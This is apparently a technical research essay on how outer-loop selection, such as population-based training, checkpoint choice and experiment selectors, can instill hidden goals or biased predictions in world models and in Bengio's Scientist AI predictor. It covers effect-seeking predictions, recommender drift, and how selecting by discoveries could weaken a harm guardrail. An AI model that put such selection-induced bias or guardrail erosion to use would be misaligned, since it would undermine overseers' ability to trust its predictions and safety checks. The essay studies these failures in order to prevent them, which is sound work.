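One explanation is that the outer loop has a longer time horizon than the inner loop. If the outer loop scores learners after ten steps, a learner that has been cooperating starts the last step in the better state. Krueger and colleagues tested this by using REINFORCE for the outer loop as well, training it to maximize the summed reward of the last $T$ steps. The learners cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1. This supports the explanation and shows that the effect does not depend on the details of population-based training.

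Population-based training also produced cooperation when it selected after every step, so a longer horizon cannot fully explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection in this case exploits a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it starts from. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago, so its current reward tends to be higher.

They give an example with five learners and no inner loop. All five cooperate until learner A starts to defect. After each step, the outer loop replaces the lowest scorer with a copy of the highest. Krueger and colleagues describe the first two steps and say that the cycle then repeats, but if we continue with the same rules, the defectors disappear:

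| Step | Learner A | Learner B | Other three | Replacement after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | B becomes a copy of A |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A becomes a copy of B, with no change in behaviour |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A becomes a copy of another cooperator |
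| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | B becomes a cooperator |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | B becomes a copy of another cooperator |

A defector scores well only on its first step after a cooperator. After that, it starts each step in the state its own defection caused, and cooperators outscore it even though the outer loop never adds up rewards over time.

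To isolate the correlation, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning without an outer loop. The agent keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action, usually takes the action with the higher average, and picks at random 10% of the time. If both states were equally common regardless of the action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But the agent's own behaviour determines the state. While it mostly cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 0.5 and raise the average for defecting. When that average becomes the higher one, the agent switches to defecting. Defections after the first usually earn −0.5, so the average falls and the agent goes back to cooperating.

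In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, with both averages near −0.07. The behavior persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, as it had in the original runs of 3,000. However, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of a defection that earned −0.5 and set the initial state to cooperation. Without these settings, it always learned to defect. The control shows that correlation can be enough to produce cooperation, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen under ordinary conditions.

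### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which keeps the outer loop in place. Each learner moves to another copy of the environment after every step. If there are more copies than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy it has already used before the outer loop selects.

In the prediction test, a learner that answers just above 0.5 still adds 0.25 to its own expected error. The next learner to enter that copy of the environment gets the easy target, which lowers its expected error by $\sigma^2$. The outer loop is then more likely to copy the second learner than the first. Swapping thus creates the situation in Demski's argument, where others get the benefit without the penalty.

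In both tests, the remedy reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level seen without an outer loop, and all the Q-learning agents learned to defect. Some cooperation remained when populations were small and the intervals between selections were short, reaching up to 20% with 10 learners and selection after every step.

Swapping also helps to establish the cause of the behaviour, because it changes only which learner experiences the consequences of an action and leaves the rules, rewards and selection method unchanged. The behaviour largely disappeared, so it must have depended on learners experiencing the consequences of their own actions.

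### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then built a less artificial environment, a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click.

Each recommendation changes two things. The user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, which affects how often such users return. The type's interest in that kind of article also grows. Let $g_x$ be the loyalty of user type $x$, $W_{x,\hat y}$ its interest in the recommended article type $\hat y$, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ two rates of change. The updates are

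$$g_x\leftarrow g_x+\alpha_1W_{x,\hat y},\qquad W_{x,\hat y}\leftarrow W_{x,\hat y}+\alpha_2,$$

after which the simulation rescales the type's interests to a fixed total length. The rates are 0.03 for loyalty and 0.003 for interest.

Suppose one type has an interest of 0.9 in the articles it receives and another has an interest of 0.3. If we ignore changes in interest, 100 visits by each raise their loyalties by 2.7 and 0.9. The probability of a visit is proportional to $e^{g_x}$, so if the two started out equal, the first type becomes $e^{1.8} \approx 6$ times as likely to visit as the second. Its more frequent visits then raise its loyalty even faster. In the simulation, a single type of user usually took over the service after a few hundred steps.

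The drift also occurs without an outer loop, because Krueger and colleagues built it into the environment. They tested whether population-based training would increase it. They trained 20 recommenders at a time and selected by accuracy every ten steps. In this experiment, the outer loop copied only parameters and did not tune hyperparameters. Over 20 trials with matched random seeds, the outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, and the mix of users and their interests changed faster. The interests also changed more in total.

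Accurate recommenders could cause more drift simply by showing people what they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared drift at equal accuracy. Population-based training produced more drift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy, but less at low accuracy. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

The evidence for an incentive is weaker here than in the small tests. Accuracy is partly a result of drift, since clicks are easier to predict once one type of user dominates. The outer loop may therefore have selected recommenders because their users had already become uniform, whatever the cause. Context swapping should reduce any drift that comes from learners benefiting from their own influence, but in this simulation it had no clear effect on drift under population-based training. Without population-based training,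 it mainly slowed learning.

Krueger and colleagues consider swapping unsuitable for this environment because the copies diverge. A recommender that has learned from one group of users may move to a copy with quite different users, for whom different predictions are correct. This is a reasonable explanation for the failure, but the experiment still lacks the control that made the small tests convincing. The results also depend on the settings, and hold when the user types start out about equally common and loyalty changes faster than interests.

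### Later work

Independent replications of these tests are hard to find, but work on recommender systems has taken up the concern. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) conjectures that repeated training and hyperparameter tuning could favour long-term manipulation of users, even if each system learns only to optimise a short-term measure. The paper does not test this conjecture on commercial systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) studies systems that optimise over long horizons and so have a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. It proposes predicting these shifts before deployment with a user model trained on past interactions, and penalising shifts outside a set considered safe. Unlike context swapping, this requires someone to decide which shifts are acceptable.

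Performative prediction is a separate field that studies models whose deployment changes the population they predict. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) explains that repeatedly retraining a model on the data its predecessor produced can settle at a fixed point. That point does not necessarily have the lowest loss when the model's effect on the data is included.

The prediction test by Krueger and colleagues is a small example of this difference. Predicting zero for both targets is the only fixed point of retraining, because it is the best prediction for the data from either state. Its long-run loss is $1+\sigma^2$, while predicting just above 0.5 for the second target has a loss of 1.25. Retraining leads to the accurate prediction, while an outer loop that scores learners after their predictions have taken effect can move them towards the lower loss.

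Real data also change for reasons that a model does not cause. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a hospital's patients getting older. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to data that drift for both kinds of reason and analyses when repeated retraining can keep up with the drift. Anyone looking outside a simulation for the effect that Krueger and colleagues found would therefore first have to separate the drift a model causes from the drift that would have happened anyway.

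### What carries over to world models

The small tests establish that an inner loop's short-sightedness does not guarantee a short-sighted result. Whether a similar effect could arise in a world model depends on several conditions that the tests combined:

| Condition | Krueger and colleagues' tests | PETS with population-based training | One checkpoint, chosen by error on fixed data | One checkpoint, chosen by planning success |
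|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outer loop passes on trained parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes, once | Yes, once |
| Selection repeats during training | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outputs affect later training data | Yes | Yes, through the planner | No | No |
| Outputs can affect the score by changing what happens | Yes | Yes, through the planner | No | Yes, through the planner |

For the prediction test, we can calculate how much depends on copying parameters. Suppose an outer loop selects only learning rates, trains a new learner with each, and scores it over a long run. If each update moves an answer a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the latest target, the answer for $y_2$ varies around zero with variance $v=\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. Let $q$ be the share of the time that it exceeds 0.5. The average loss is then

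$$(1+v)\big(1+(1-q)\sigma^2\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.4$, $v$ is 0.25 and $q$ is about 0.16, so the loss is about $1.25+1.05\sigma^2$, which is worse than the $1+\sigma^2$ of a learner that stays at zero. A higher learning rate produces more answers above 0.5, but the noise it adds to both predictions always raises the loss by more than the easier targets lower it, so selection would favour the lowest learning rate and accurate answers. The outer loop in this test therefore needs to copy parameters to preserve the lucky deviations. With more hyperparameters, such as one that shifts all the answers upwards, selecting settings alone could be enough.

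When a developer trains on a fixed dataset and picks one checkpoint by its error on other recorded data, there is no incentive, hidden or otherwise, for the model to make later targets easier. The next image in a recording is the same whatever the model predicted for the previous one. Repeating the selection many times would not change this, although it could overfit the test data.

Training on several steps does not change it either. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that training language models rewards some attention to later predictions, even though the loss scores one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a transformer, later positions use features computed at earlier ones, so later errors also train those features. TD-MPC2's encoder similarly learns from errors several steps ahead. On recorded data, this can lead a model to compute features early because they will be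 useful later, but it can't reward an output for changing the recording.

An agent that collects its own data is closer to the setup in the tests, because its planner's actions determine what the model has to predict next. For example, the PETS agents that kept falling over were easier to predict than the successful ones. Selecting by return works against such agents. But if a developer instead ran population-based training on them and scored them by prediction error on their own latest experience, the outer loop could favour models that led the planner to fall. No reward would be involved, and every inner loss would still measure only accuracy.

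The size of the learner also matters. The learners in the small tests have one or two parameters, so one lucky change is enough to produce the profitable behaviour. Krueger and colleagues kept the tests this simple so that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive the outer loop revealed. In a world model with millions of parameters, a useful manipulation might require many coordinated changes, which are unlikely to occur by chance. However, a larger model can represent the effects of its outputs, which these learners cannot. The tests don't show which of these differences matters more.

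The failing predictor also shows that a training process can select a prediction for its effects without producing a model that does the same. An answer above 0.5 survived training because of what it caused, but the learner is only a pair of stored numbers. If someone froze it and cut the link between its answer and the next state, its answer would stay the same. The test for predictions chosen for their effects changes only what a prediction would cause, so by that test the frozen learner has a fixed bias that someone could measure and subtract. If training and selection were still running, cutting the link would remove the advantage, and the answers would return to zero.

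Selecting a checkpoint by planning success is like this arrangement in one respect, because a prediction can help a checkpoint win through its effects. During the trials, the model's predictions influence the planner's actions, and the outcome of those actions determines the score. The robot that overestimated its own speed reached its target this way. However, the choice happens only once and the model does not train on the trial results, so selection cannot build on a lucky error by favouring a larger one in the next round.

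## The Scientist AI proposal with an experiment selector attached

PETS and LeWorldModel are tools for planning, so their developers have little reason to ignore how well they plan. Scientist AI's developers want a predictor that no goal has shaped, but they also want it to help with research, which requires choosing experiments. Connecting the predictor to a program that chooses them would reopen several of the routes by which a goal can influence a model.

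### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain a set of observations and gives each a probability. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and uses the theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true. Below, "predictor" means the two parts together.

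The Scientist AI is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, which weights each theory by its prior probability and by how well it explains the data. The prior and the data determine one correct probability for every question, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for the influence it would have. A real network only approximates the posterior, though Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power.

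They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to reporting probabilities, and aims to remove goal-directedness altogether. By goal-directedness they mean preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained in the usual way has no such preference, but one whose loss counts one class twice as heavily does. If an event in that class has a true probability $p$, the weighted loss is lowest at

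$$q=\frac{2p}{1+p},$$

so the classifier reports an even chance as two in three. A loss that only scores predictions can therefore still produce biased ones.

Bengio and colleagues also describe how agency could return. A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal and have a program carry out the answers. Publishing the system's election forecast could also influence the election. To avoid this second problem, they suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no effect. To prevent dangerous uses more generally, another copy of the system can act as a guardrail and withhold an answer if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

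The same paper claims that a system of this kind can design experiments from its probabilities, without an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

### Training that ignores consequences

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues, several of them at LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded, turned the idea into explicit requirements. The training objective, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint may not reward, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. Developers may choose checkpoints only by scores computed from the fixed training dataset, and they may use what they observe after deployment only by adding it to the dataset for a new training run. These rules are stricter than the definition of a goal-free model used so far, which covers only the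 loss.

A formal version of the requirement resembles the sign-reversal test. It swaps possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, leaves the past unchanged, and tests whether training treats the swapped predictor the same way. In one example, a number starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time, and the published prediction influences the direction. A predictor that is unaffected by swapping left and right cannot steer the number towards +5 from every position, because any pull towards +5 on one side of zero comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It could still hold the number near zero, because the swap leaves zero in place. Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out exactly how the formal version relates to the informal rule.

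Separate code, called the scaffold, decides how to use the predictions and must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. When several forecasts would each come true if published, as in the earlier share price example, the scaffold has to choose between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also places this choice outside the predictor. The scaffold can also propose actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), it proposes a software patch, which goes ahead only if the predictor's forecasts meet preset safety thresholds.

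### Choosing experiments by information gain

An experiment selector would fit naturally into the scaffold. A standard criterion is expected information gain, the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty on average. For an experiment $e$ with outcome $y$ and a set of theories $T$, it is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(e)=H(T)-\mathbb{E}_y\big[H(T\mid y,e)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If two theories are equally likely, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. Suppose an experiment gives a positive result with probability 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second. Either result raises one theory to 0.9 and leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. An experiment whose result is a coin toss under both theories is just as hard to predict but gains nothing.

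Calculating the expected information gain exactly requires averaging over all theories and outcomes. To save time, an engineer might train a small selector network on the predictor's latent state, so that both share one encoder. If training adjusts the selector to pick experiments with a higher expected gain and its gradient reaches the predictor, training can also raise the expected gain by changing the predictor's confidence. Suppose the evidence supports the first theory with probability 0.9. The experiment above then has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits. If the predictor reports 0.5 instead, the calculated gain rises to 0.53 bits, so this gradient would favour understated confidence. A stop-gradient between the latent state and the selector would block it.

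An auxiliary loss could instead train a head to predict how useful each recorded experiment was. With fixed records and an ordinary squared error, this loss passes the sign-reversal test for the same reason Dreamer's reward head does. Like that head, it could still make the predictor's accuracy uneven. The effect could be small, just as removing the reward gradient had only a small effect on DreamerV2's typical score. The loss also seems to satisfy the 2026 rule, because it rewards accuracy about past experiments and gives no credit for making future ones useful.

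For predictions about the future, Bengio and colleagues suggest a loss of the form

$$J(Q)=J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};D_n)+J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}};\mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big),$$

where $D_n$ is the dataset, $Q_{\text{past}}$ holds the predictions that explain it, and $Q_{\text{future}}$ holds the predictions about what happens next. The stop-gradient keeps errors about the future from changing the explanations. A forecast of the next experiment's usefulness would belong to the second term. But if one network computes both sets of predictions, the second term still updates the weights they share. The stop-gradient blocks only the path through the past predictions themselves, so a shared encoder would need a further block. Bengio and colleagues note that they have not analysed whether the construction meets their formal requirement.

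### Keeping the version with the most discoveries

Suppose a laboratory tests battery additives and counts an additive as a discovery if it makes the battery last longer. Each test settles whether one additive works, so its expected information gain is the entropy of the predicted result, which is highest when the predicted chance of success is 50%. The team tries three versions of the predictor, each fixed during the trial. The selector always tests the kind of additive with the highest expected information gain. Log loss is the average penalty, in bits, for giving the actual result a low probability, so lower is better.

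| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for salts (80% work) | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Prediction for solvents (40% work) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Prediction for waxes (none work) | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Selector tests | Solvents | Salts | Waxes |
| Discoveries per 100 tests | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Expected gain per test, by its own estimate | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Log loss on its own tests | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
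| Log loss on equal numbers of all three | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Version A is accurate about everything, but a team that chooses between the versions by counting discoveries keeps Version B. B underestimates the salts, which makes testing them look more informative, so the selector tests them more, and they are the additives most likely to work. The error compensates for a mismatch, since the selector chooses informative tests while the team wants working additives. The robot with the short-sighted planner benefited from a wrong model in the same way.

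Scoring the versions by information gain instead of discoveries would not help if each version's own probabilities determine its score. Version B would win again because it reports the most uncertainty.

A similar choice could weaken the guardrail, which relies on the predictor's estimates of harm. Suppose the laboratory has 100 salts to test and half are a fire risk. If the predictor is accurate, the guardrail blocks 50 tests and the rest yield about 40 discoveries. If it misses the risk, all 100 tests go ahead and yield about 80. A team that selects the predictor by the number of discoveries would keep the version that misses the risk.

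In the main safety theorem of the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is how much training can increase that share. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because no training signal favours dangerous predictors, but choosing by discoveries could introduce one.

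Choosing once among trained versions can increase the risk only by a limited amount. If each of 40 versions has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, the team has at most a 40-in-a-million chance of keeping a dangerous one. Repeated selection that copies parameters, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, could multiply the risk in every round.

Bengio and colleagues use the example of a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how unlikely the coordinated errors behind a serious harm would be. The chatbot's guardrail would have to fail at 100 points for each of 100 users. If the failures were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues note that the theorem does not assume independence. This matters for the fire risk, because one missing feature in the latent state could make the predictor underestimate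 the danger of every flammable salt at once.

### Is the result an agent?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In its main example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is usually on the right. If the cheese moves to the left and the mouse can learn this, the mouse changes direction. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

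The procedure changes how the world responds and checks whether the rule that produces the output adapts. It also checks whether this adaptation disappears when the output has no effect on anything. If both happen, the output counts as a decision, and the procedure can identify the outcome it serves.

We can apply this to the laboratory by reversing the selector, so that it tests the additives with the lowest expected gain. This changes the effect of the predictions but not the chemistry. The selector now tests the waxes under versions A and B, which produces no discoveries. Under version C it tests the salts, which produces 80 discoveries per 100 tests, so the team keeps C instead of B. If the laboratory picks additives at random, every version averages 40 discoveries per 100 tests, and reversing the selector makes no difference. By the causal criterion, then, the predictor, the selector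 and the team's selection process together form an agent whose goal is discoveries.

Even without selection by discoveries, the selector makes the combined system an agent with information gain as its goal, because the system would choose different experiments if they revealed different things. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic when its predictor is not, so the dispute is about the predictor.

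Once training and selection are over, the predictor alone is not an agent by this criterion, because Version B would still give salts a 50% chance if someone reversed the selector. Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats and frozen policies the same way. An existing thermostat does not adapt if the heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, and argue that the creation process is often relevant when looking for goal-directed behaviour. By that wider standard, Version B's prediction about salts is part of a goal-directed process, even though B itself has only a fixed bias.

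The wider standard may also cover more than critics of Scientist AI want. Kenton and colleagues analyse an actor that follows a critic's advice, and they classify the critic as an agent because training makes it seek accurate estimates. By the same reasoning, an ordinary predictor together with its training process would be an agent with accuracy as its goal. This harmless case differs from Version B in how the output affects the score. A prediction scored against fixed records affects only its own score, whereas under selection by discoveries it affects the score by changing which experiments take place.

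The actor and critic also show why auditing one component can mislead. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent suggests that the system has no incentive to influence its environment, while a coarser diagram of the whole system shows that it does. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the classification depends on which variables the analyst includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the more basic criticism that the procedure relies on special variables for the rules that govern a system without settling what counts as one, so two descriptions of essentially the same system can get different answers. Stating which change would have led to which different predictor is therefore more informative than reporting only whether the system is an agent.

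### Choosing by held-out predictive score

A defender of the design could reasonably reply that the team can score every version on the same recorded experiments held out of training and ignore what the selector achieves. In the table, Version A has the lowest log loss on an equal mix of additives. It would still have the lowest loss if someone reversed the selector, because the recorded results would not change. This scoring method follows the 2026 rule of choosing between checkpoints using only scores from fixed data.

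Information gain is also less arbitrary than most goals. Swapping the names of two theories leaves the expected gain of every experiment unchanged, so the selector does not favour one answer over another. This matters because Bengio and colleagues' 2025 definition describes a goal as an arbitrary choice between an outcome and its negation. But the symmetry covers only the answers, so a selector that maximises information over a long period would still prefer a working laboratory to a closed one, and more equipment to less. Swapping the theories would not reveal this preference, just as swapping left and right did not rule out holding the number at zero.

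The reply is weaker when the held-out data come from experiments that the selector chose. If the team scores each version on its own tests, Version C gets the best score, a log loss of 0.86, although it is wrong about waxes and leads to no discoveries. It gives waxes a 45% chance of success, so the selector tests them, and they always fail. Because C gives failure a probability of 55%, its log loss on waxes is lower than A's on the solvents, whose outcomes are truly uncertain. Although the score measures only prediction, a version can improve it by changing what the laboratory tests.

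Using the same held-out data for every version prevents this but can leave errors undetected. If Version A's selector collected the data, they cover only solvents, and all three versions get the same score. Another version might wrongly give salts only a 5% chance of working. Its own experiments would never expose the mistake, because its selector would never test salts.

The selector's choices need not mislead an exact Bayesian if the records include the reason for each experiment, because the result then supports the same theories whatever that reason was. A trained network only approximates an exact Bayesian and will usually be more accurate about the kinds of experiment that dominate its data. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody select the data in order to steer the predictor's later effects. They think such steering is unlikely to happen by accident, and they do not analyze deliberate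 attacks of this kind. An information-gain selector chooses data systematically, though not as an attack, and successive training runs could build on its choices.

The causal criterion is difficult to apply to such a sequence of runs. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that optimizes for the clicks predicted by a model of its users instead of real clicks. If developers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the model and therefore the recommender's policy. Similarly, reversing the experiment selector would change the next dataset and therefore the next predictor, even if the team chose every version by held-out score. Some of that change is ordinary learning from different data. The change would be evidence of a goal only if it served some outcome other than accuracy.

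Setting aside some randomly chosen experiments for evaluation would remove much of the problem. If 24 of 30 randomly chosen salts worked, that result would be more than 300 times as likely under Version A's prediction as under Version B's. The team would have to keep these results out of training and run the tests whatever the selector recommended. But random testing cannot include experiments that are too dangerous to run. No result will correct the guardrail if it wrongly blocks a safe experiment, and an accident may be the only evidence that it wrongly allowed a dangerous one.

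## How much of the planner's objective each route can carry

In the laboratory example, the goal affects the predictor only when the team picks one of three finished versions. In Dreamer, the reward head's error reaches the encoder at every training update. The seven cases also differ in whether reversing the reward would change anything, and in what experiments have found:

| Case and route | Does the reward's sign matter? | What the signal changes | How often it acts | Shown by experiment | Possible but not shown |
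|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer: reward head and, in DreamerV3, very probably the critic | Not for the reward head; for the critic, once the actor adapts | Parameters | Every update | None of the three effects; the tests measured scores | Uneven accuracy |
| Dreamer variants: value, action and mask targets | No, on fixed data | Parameters | Every update | Uneven accuracy (MuDreamer blurred video backgrounds) | Uneven accuracy that hides a hazard |
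| TD-MPC2: reward and value losses | Yes, for the value loss | Parameters | Every update | None of the three effects | Uneven accuracy; a slight bias from inflated values |
| PETS: tuning by return | Yes, in the selection | Hyperparameters, and also parameters in population-based training | After each run, or repeatedly during it | Uneven accuracy, from the data | Biased predictions |
| LeWorldModel and DINO-WM: choice by planning success | There is no reward, but a different goal could change the choice | Design settings, and which parameters the developer keeps | Once per choice | None of the three effects | Uneven accuracy; biased predictions that improve the ranking of plans |
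| Krueger and colleagues: population-based training | There is no reward in the prediction test | Parameters and learning rate | Every interval | Biased predictions that survived because of their effects | A model that itself chooses predictions for their effects |
| Scientist AI: choice by discoveries, or the selector's gradient | Yes | Parameters | Once per choice, or every update | Nothing, since nobody has run the experiment | All three effects |

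The unevenness in the PETS row came from the data the agents collected, so it is not evidence about tuning. The only biased predictions in the table come from learners with one or two parameters, after an outer loop had repeatedly copied the successful learners. Whether a larger model could acquire a similar bias depends partly on how much of the planner's objective each route can carry.

### What a single choice can convey

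A choice among $N$ models has $N$ possible results, so it can convey at most $\log_2 N$ bits about the goal, or 4 bits for 16 models. It reaches this limit only if every model is equally likely to be chosen and the score alone determines the choice.

A second figure measures how far the choice shifts the distribution of models that the developer ends up with. Suppose the developer trains $N$ models independently and keeps the one with the best score. Let $u$ be the share of all possible training runs that would have scored worse than a given model. For a single run, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is

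$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For 16 models, this gives about 1.84 nats, or 2.6 bits. The figure is below 4 bits because ordinary training could also have produced the selected model.

Researchers use the same formula when a language model writes $N$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which several earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit on how far this selection shifts the distribution of answers. If only two answers are possible and they are equally likely, keeping the best of 16 samples shifts the distribution by about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84.

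The formula is nearly exact when every outcome is improbable. Trained networks meet this condition, since two runs almost never end with the same parameters. A single yes-or-no property, such as whether the network overestimates movement to the right, may shift by much less.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the limit to other measures of the distance between distributions. For the strictest measure, the limit is $\ln N$, so keeping the best of $N$ can make no outcome more than $N$ times as likely. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result for data analysis, where an earlier step with $N$ possible results can raise the probability of a bad outcome in a later step at most $N$-fold. The same limit applied to the laboratory's choice among 40 versions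 of its predictor.

A limit on the average number of bits gives much weaker protection. Dwork and colleagues point out that a procedure that conveys $k$ bits on average can raise the probability of an event from $\delta$ to as much as $k/(2\log_2(1/\delta))$. With 4 bits and a one-in-a-million event, that is about 10%. For example, a developer might usually pick a model at random but occasionally keep training new ones until a very rare kind appears. The average number of bits would be low, but rare models would appear far more often than in ordinary training.

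### Why repeated rounds and gradients can convey more

When selection repeats, the factors multiply and the bits add. Ten rounds of choosing one of 16 models can convey 40 bits. After five rounds, the factor is $16^5$, just over a million, so the limit no longer rules out even a one-in-a-million danger. Each round must introduce new models or variations, though, because scoring the same 16 models ten times is still choosing among 16.

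Russo and Zou (2015) derive the same addition in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* from the chain rule of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Each step adds only what it reveals beyond the earlier steps, so the total can be well below the sum of the separate limits. *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (2018) applies the chain rule to training algorithms that add noise at each update.

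Population-based training conveys more information per round than a single choice, because the outer loop picks both which members to replace and which to copy. In the news-service simulation, it replaced the worst four of 20 recommenders with copies drawn from the best four. There are about 8.8 million ways to pick those two groups (4,845 × 1,820), so each round can convey up to 23 bits to the population as a whole. The limit over a hundred rounds is about 2,300 bits.

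Gradients have no such small limit, because every update changes every parameter by an amount that depends on the data. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* roughly estimates that, for language models, supervised learning provides bits in proportion to the number of tokens, while policy-gradient reinforcement learning provides about one bit per attempt, since the signal is mainly whether the attempt did better than expected. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, would therefore provide about 320,000 bits.

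A reward head can receive more information about the planner's objective than model selection can provide, because it learns from a recorded reward at every step. The multitask TD-MPC2 agents trained on 545 million transitions. If each reward contained a hundredth of a bit that the rest of the data did not, the total would be about 5.5 million bits. Choosing among 16 models provides at most four bits, so a developer would need more than a million rounds to match that total.

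A route with a high limit can still have little effect. DreamerV2's typical score hardly changed when its developers stopped the reward head's gradient. The content of the bits also matters. Whether an agent should maximise a reward or its negative is a single bit. A reward head that passes the sign-reversal test can convey millions of bits about which features matter without conveying that one, but a single choice between two models by return can convey it. The reward head is therefore more likely to make accuracy uneven, while selection by return could favour a bias despite its much lower limit.

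A few hundred bits can also have a large effect on a capable network. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers that modify a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. They take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is also the limit for 52 rounds of choosing one of 16. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1. Training all the parameters raised it to 55.2.

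Morris and colleagues report that a small update raised a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 76% to 91%, though their comparison across benchmarks lists the model at 88.2% before the update. The update probably brought out abilities that the network already had. A predictor as broad as Scientist AI might also have many abilities that such an update could bring out, but a world model trained on one simulated robot would have far fewer.

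### A trait that the score does not measure

A developer who selects by return does not measure bias but can still change it. Let $S$ be a model's score and $B$ its bias, such as how far it overestimates progress towards the goal. Express both in standard deviations from the average of the candidates. If $S$ and $B$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, models with score $S$ have an average bias of $\rho S$. Choosing the highest of $N$ scores therefore gives

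$$\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{chosen}}]=\rho\,m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 models, $m_N$ is about 1.77, so a correlation of 0.3 produces a shift of 0.53 standard deviations. If the candidates' biases average zero with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the chosen model will overestimate progress by about 1.1 centimetres on average. It will have more bias than the average candidate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a model picked at random.

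Errors in the scores weaken this effect. If a model succeeds at 90% of tasks, a test with 50 trials has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. Suppose the candidates' true success rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points. The correlation between measured and true success is then

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2+4.2^2}}\approx0.43,$$

and the shift in bias falls to 0.53 × 0.43, or about 0.23 standard deviations.

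| Models compared | Limit in bits | Shift with exact scores | Shift with 50 trials per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.41 |

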